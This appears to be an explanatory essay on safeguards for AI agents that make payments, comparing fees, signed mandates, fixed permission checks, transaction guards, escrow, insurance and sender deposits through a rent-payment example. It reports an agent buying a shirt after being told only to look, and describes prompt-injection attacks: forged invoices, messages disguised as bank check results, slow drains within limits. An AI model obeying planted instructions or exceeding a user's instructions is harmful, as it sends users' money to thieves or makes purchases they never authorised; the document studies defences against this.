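The gate could collect the fee through a second device, such as a card reader, so that a thief would need to control both devices. But a free tap on the card reader would be just as hard to fake, because the protection comes from having two separate devices.

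A price limits a thief who has stolen the means of approval and keeps using it. With $20 of prepaid credit and a $2 fee per approval, the thief can approve at most ten transfers. A rule that allows only ten approvals a day has the same effect without charging honest users.

The fee might still be worthwhile if it made deceived tenants check more carefully. If it halved the share of planted transfers that get through, from 2% to 1%, the odds that a completed transfer is genuine would rise to about 8,700 to 1, even if one in ten genuine users gave up. But that effect is untested and may wear off, and a free notice that the account is new might work better.

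The argument is weakest for strangers, because it assumes the user pays. Someone writing to the assistant for the first time has no approved device and no record of honest dealing. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that on public blockchains a program can already use financial services without the identity checks a bank would require. An agent may therefore have to deal with another agent that nobody can vouch for. A deposit from the stranger is some evidence that they don't expect a complaint, but not of what the user wants.

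### Signed mandates

Payment companies are mostly working on better records of what the user allowed, not on a price. A detailed example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The Alliance is using AP2 and work from Mastercard as the starting point for common specifications.

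AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it, including the one that supplies the card details. A closed mandate of either kind applies to one finished order, while an open one lists conditions that a later order must meet.

When the user is present, the merchant signs the finished order and the agent drafts both mandates. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows them to the user and asks for consent, perhaps with a fingerprint. The surface must run on ordinary software with no language model. The signed mandates include a hash of the order, so the agent can't use them for a different one.

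A user who will be away signs open mandates in advance. These might name the acceptable shops and products and set a budget. They also name the agent's signing key, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. The agent later signs closed mandates for a specific order. The merchant must check the order against the user's conditions before completing it, and the supplier of the card details must check the payment before releasing those details. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant who is unsure can bring the user back to confirm.

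The agent can't use the trusted surface, and approval through it is free. AP2 therefore falls under the first case of the argument against cost gates.

Some of AP2's protections still depend on parties that could be dishonest or compromised. The merchant checks whether the goods match the user's conditions, so if the merchant is the criminal, only the payment conditions, such as the budget, protect the card details. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it learns that the previous attempt failed. This prevents an honest agent from buying twice, but an agent controlled by a planted instruction might ignore the rule. In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the user's, so the signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's consent.

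*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) described a more general gap that August. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent company records the instruction not to buy, and the payment company records a charge. All three records can be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The agent can buy the shirt because the user gave it access to the account weeks earlier and that access is still valid.

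Luitel thinks AP2 can provide evidence for a dispute like this, but notes that it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep their records. A good record can resolve a dispute even if it didn't prevent the purchase. AP2's current rules would prevent this purchase if the shop followed them, because the agent would have no mandate to buy a shirt. But a shop that still accepts an ordinary login would sell the agent the shirt.

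Card companies are building similar records. Mastercard describes its version, Verifiable Intent, as cryptographic proof of what the user authorised. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely share that information today, and EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to do so.

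American Express' *The next generation of commerce* states that the company published specifications for what it calls Intent Intelligence in April 2026. In October, it followed with a recommended framework for the whole industry. As Zerucha (2026) describes it in *AMEX, Marqeta, Visa, PayPal Among Giants Announcing Fintech Products And Partnerships*, the card issuer receives the customer's authenticated intent before the agent completes a purchase. That intent then serves as a control for the rest of the transaction. In principle, this lets the issuer decline a purchase that doesn't match the customer's intent instead of refunding it.

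*ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent finds products and prepares the order, and the user can check the final cart and must confirm each purchase. This simpler approach works for occasional shopping but would be tiring for a bookkeeper with 300 invoices a month.

If the tenant approves a payment to the wrong Novak, any of these schemes will record the approval accurately but won't catch the mistake. AP2 also isn't well suited to rent, because it was written for shops that can sign an order, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a later addition.

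### What a fixed check stopped

A limit on an agent's actions is useful only if something enforces it. *APort Vault* tested this with 4,371 attempts to talk a payment agent into sending money, collected from a public contest in a simulated bank. The benchmark replays them on 14 models from eight companies. In half the tests, any transfer the model requests goes through. In the other half, ordinary software first checks the transfer against a written permission that lists the allowed recipients and amounts.

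The most useful results come from the three difficulty levels where the agent was allowed to pay only some recipients. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs ended with a payment to a forbidden recipient. With it, none of 69,297 did, and 25,370 of those runs still included a successful payment. The check refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested, 148 of them because of the recipient.

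One trick caused 112 of the 140 failures. The attackers disguised part of their message as a result from the bank's own recipient check, and this worked on seven of the models at least once. The trick had no effect on the fixed check because that check depends only on who would receive the money, not on the conversation.

The zero failure rate with the check is less certain than it looks from the number of runs. The replayed attacks came from just 790 contest sessions, and 24 of those produced all 140 failures without the check. Allowing for that, the true rate with the check could be as high as 0.38% of sessions. The benchmark included no genuine customers, so it doesn't show how many legitimate payments the check would refuse. The founder of the company that develops the check designed and ran the tests, but has published nearly all the data.

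A list of allowed recipients also can't show whether anyone was entitled to order a payment. At one level, the models requested a transfer in 79.4% of the runs without the check, almost always to the approved recipient. If the tenant's list includes both Novaks, the check will allow a payment to either.

### When the payment changes after the check

A blockchain transfer can also be harmless when software checks it but harmful when it runs, because an attacker may be able to change a price or a program in between. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, built a guard against this. The guard holds the wallet's signing key, so the agent can't sign anything itself. It tries the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and checks the result against the owner's policy, allowing for small errors in prices. It then attaches conditions to the real transaction, such as a minimum amount the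 payee must receive. If the conditions don't hold when the transaction runs, the wallet cancels all of it.

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were attacks.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Legitimate activity allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved recipients and programs | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Trial run and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% |

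In 50 of the attacks, something changed between the check and the transaction. The trial run missed all 50, but under the full guard no attacker gained anything.

The nine attacks that succeeded against the full guard were all slow drains. The attacker got the agent to make a long series of trades, each losing about 1.8% of its value, which was within the policy's limit of 3% per trade. A budget of $5,000 per session eventually stopped the series. Attackers took between $4,530 and $4,760 each time, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 when nothing protected the wallet, and could start again in the next session.

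Budgets can also block honest users. In a separate test of 200 random legitimate transactions over five sessions, the budget blocked nine because ordinary trading costs had used it up. Like a fee, a budget has to leave room for legitimate use, and an attacker can use that room too.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the success rates don't predict how well the guard would do against real thieves. The guard's extra checks add about 10 cents to $3 per transaction, depending on how busy the network is. That is close to the $2 fee in the rent example, but here the money pays for checking what the transaction does.

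*APEX* (2026) describes a similar defence for agents that do more than make payments. Before the agent reads anything untrustworthy, the software turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each detail may come from. The software then blocks any action that doesn't match the contract. No attacks succeeded on five of the six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth.

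APEX doesn't protect against harm that the user's own request allows. If the tenant says "pay the landlord's invoice into whatever account it gives", the contract will accept the account number from a forged invoice. If the tenant asked for "the usual account" instead, the contract would rule out a new one. As with AP2, the protection depends on how precisely the user states what is allowed.

### Escrow and insurance

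Some arrangements change who pays for a bad payment rather than trying to prevent it. With escrow, a third party holds the tenant's $400 until a condition is met, such as the landlord confirming receipt. This helps if the condition depends on someone who knows the truth. If the tenant has to release the money, they will do so if they believe the thief's email, and an assistant with access to their mailbox might release it without asking.

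Insurance spreads losses from theft over many users. If one transfer in 10,000 goes to a thief and nobody recovers the money, the average loss on a $400 transfer is 4 cents. An insurer could perhaps charge 5 cents to cover it. Paying the premium isn't evidence that the user intended the transfer, because the premium is the same for a genuine transfer and one planted by a thief. But it is much less than a $2 fee, and the victim gets the $400 back.

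*American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reported in April that American Express had promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's errors. The protection will apply only if the customer has authorised a registered agent and the agent has sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent.

The intent record determines which losses count as agent errors. An agent that buys a shirt after being told only to look for one has clearly made an error. The protection presumably wouldn't apply to a customer who orders the wrong shirt, because the purchase matches the record.

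Whoever covers the losses has a reason to reduce them. In Britain, the firms that had to refund fraud victims strengthened their controls, and an insurer of agents could refuse to cover models that are easy to hijack. A developer could also post a large bond to compensate victims, which would give it a reason to test its agent thoroughly. But neither insurance nor a bond gives the gate any evidence of whether the tenant meant to send this $400.

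### What each kind of cost can do

The table compares the costs that somebody could bear for an agent's action.

| Cost | Who bears it | What it shows | How it fails | What it does well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the agent's wallet | The user | The agent had money | A planted instruction can spend it | Limits volume while the balance lasts |
| Fee paid on a separate device | The user | Someone with the device accepted the charge | Deceived or mistaken users pay too | Can fund compensation |
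| Deposit from the user | The user | The user doesn't expect a complaint | Users who are mistaken don't expect one either, and savings get tied up | Discourages users from abusing a service |
| Deposit from a stranger | The sender | The sender doesn't expect a complaint | Stolen money and hacked accounts get around it | Prices first contact and can compensate victims |
| Proof-of-work | Whoever owns the computer | A computer did the work | One harmful action needs very little of it | Rations access to a busy server |
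| Typing or a puzzle | Whoever does it, possibly the agent | Someone or something made an effort | Agents can do it | Typing who the money is for can expose a slip |
| Delay | The user, who waits | Nobody objected in time | Nobody looks, or the payment is urgent | Gives people time to notice a mistake |
| Insurance premium | All users | Nothing about a single command | Good and bad commands cost the same | Pays for losses |

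The most effective costs rarely work as signals of the user's intent. The stranger's deposit is the main one that works as a signal, but it is evidence about the stranger rather than the user.

### Combining the methods for the rent

The tenant could combine several of these methods. Suppose the assistant may send up to $450 a month to the landlord's known account and up to $150 a month to the plumber's without asking. Any other payment needs the tenant's approval on a separate device, which shows the payee, the amount and the history of payments to that account. Ordinary software fills in the screen from the bank's records. Once approved, the payment waits until the next morning, and the tenant can cancel it before then. A sender the tenant has never dealt with must post a deposit before the assistant reads their message.

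In the first case, a thief's email tells the assistant to send $400 to a new account. The account isn't on the list, so the assistant can't pay it without the tenant's approval. If the tenant didn't ask for a transfer, the request on the device will look odd and the tenant can refuse it.

The case is harder if the assistant believes the email and tells the tenant that the landlord has changed banks. The device would then show that the account is new and that the last 24 rent payments went elsewhere. A tenant who approves anyway has until morning to phone the landlord on the number in the lease, but the thief gets the money if the tenant doesn't call.

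In the second case, the tenant picks the plumber by mistake. No outsider is involved and both Novaks are on the list, but $400 is more than the plumber's limit, so the payment goes to the device. There the tenant sees "Novak Plumbing" and perhaps that the largest earlier payment was $120. If the tenant taps without reading, they can still notice the mistake during the overnight delay. The limit wouldn't stop a smaller mistake, such as $100 sent to the plumber instead of the landlord.

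In the third case, the tenant has forgotten paying the rent on Monday. A list of allowed recipients wouldn't block a second payment, because the payee and the amount are both right. But Monday's payment used $400 of the landlord's $450 limit, so the second one needs approval, and the device shows the date of the first.

Most months, the tenant wouldn't have to do anything. If ten of the bookkeeper's 300 invoices were unusual enough to fall outside the limits, there would be ten approvals a month instead of 300, which should make each one easier to take seriously. The main drawback is that urgent payments to new accounts have to wait. This is inconvenient when rent really is due tonight at a new bank, but thieves also often claim that a payment is urgent.

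The deposit matters only in the first case, because in the other two no stranger sent anything. It makes each attempt more expensive, and the other safeguards allow it to be small. Suppose the assistant runs on a weak model that acts on one planted email in four, and the bank stops half of the thief's transfers. Without other safeguards, each email is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × $400, or $50, to the thief. If the thief loses the deposit nine times in ten, the deposit must be more than about $56 to make the email unprofitable. If the device and the delay stop 49 of every 50 remaining transfers, the email is worth only $1, and a deposit of $1.12 is enough. A new plumber might well risk $1.12 to have a first invoice read, but probably not $56.

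Lost deposits could also compensate victims. A thief who sent 1,000 of these emails would steal about $1,000 on average and lose about $1,008 in deposits, enough to repay everyone. Any deposit large enough to make the attack unprofitable would also cover the victims' losses on average, as long as the thief puts up their own money.

These figures assume that somebody notices the bad emails. If an assistant ignores a hidden instruction, the tenant may never learn about it, and the thief gets the deposit back. If the thief lost the deposit only one time in ten, the deposit would have to be more than $10. A thief who has broken into the landlord's mailbox wouldn't pay a deposit, because the tenant already knows that sender.

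Ordinary email also has no way to collect deposits. Until it does, the assistant could refuse to act on payment details from unknown senders and pass them to the tenant. That would be about as safe as requiring a deposit, but the thief would lose no money and the tenant would have to handle every new plumber's invoice by hand. The deposit's main benefit is saving the tenant that work, because the assistant can handle messages from strangers willing to risk a dollar.
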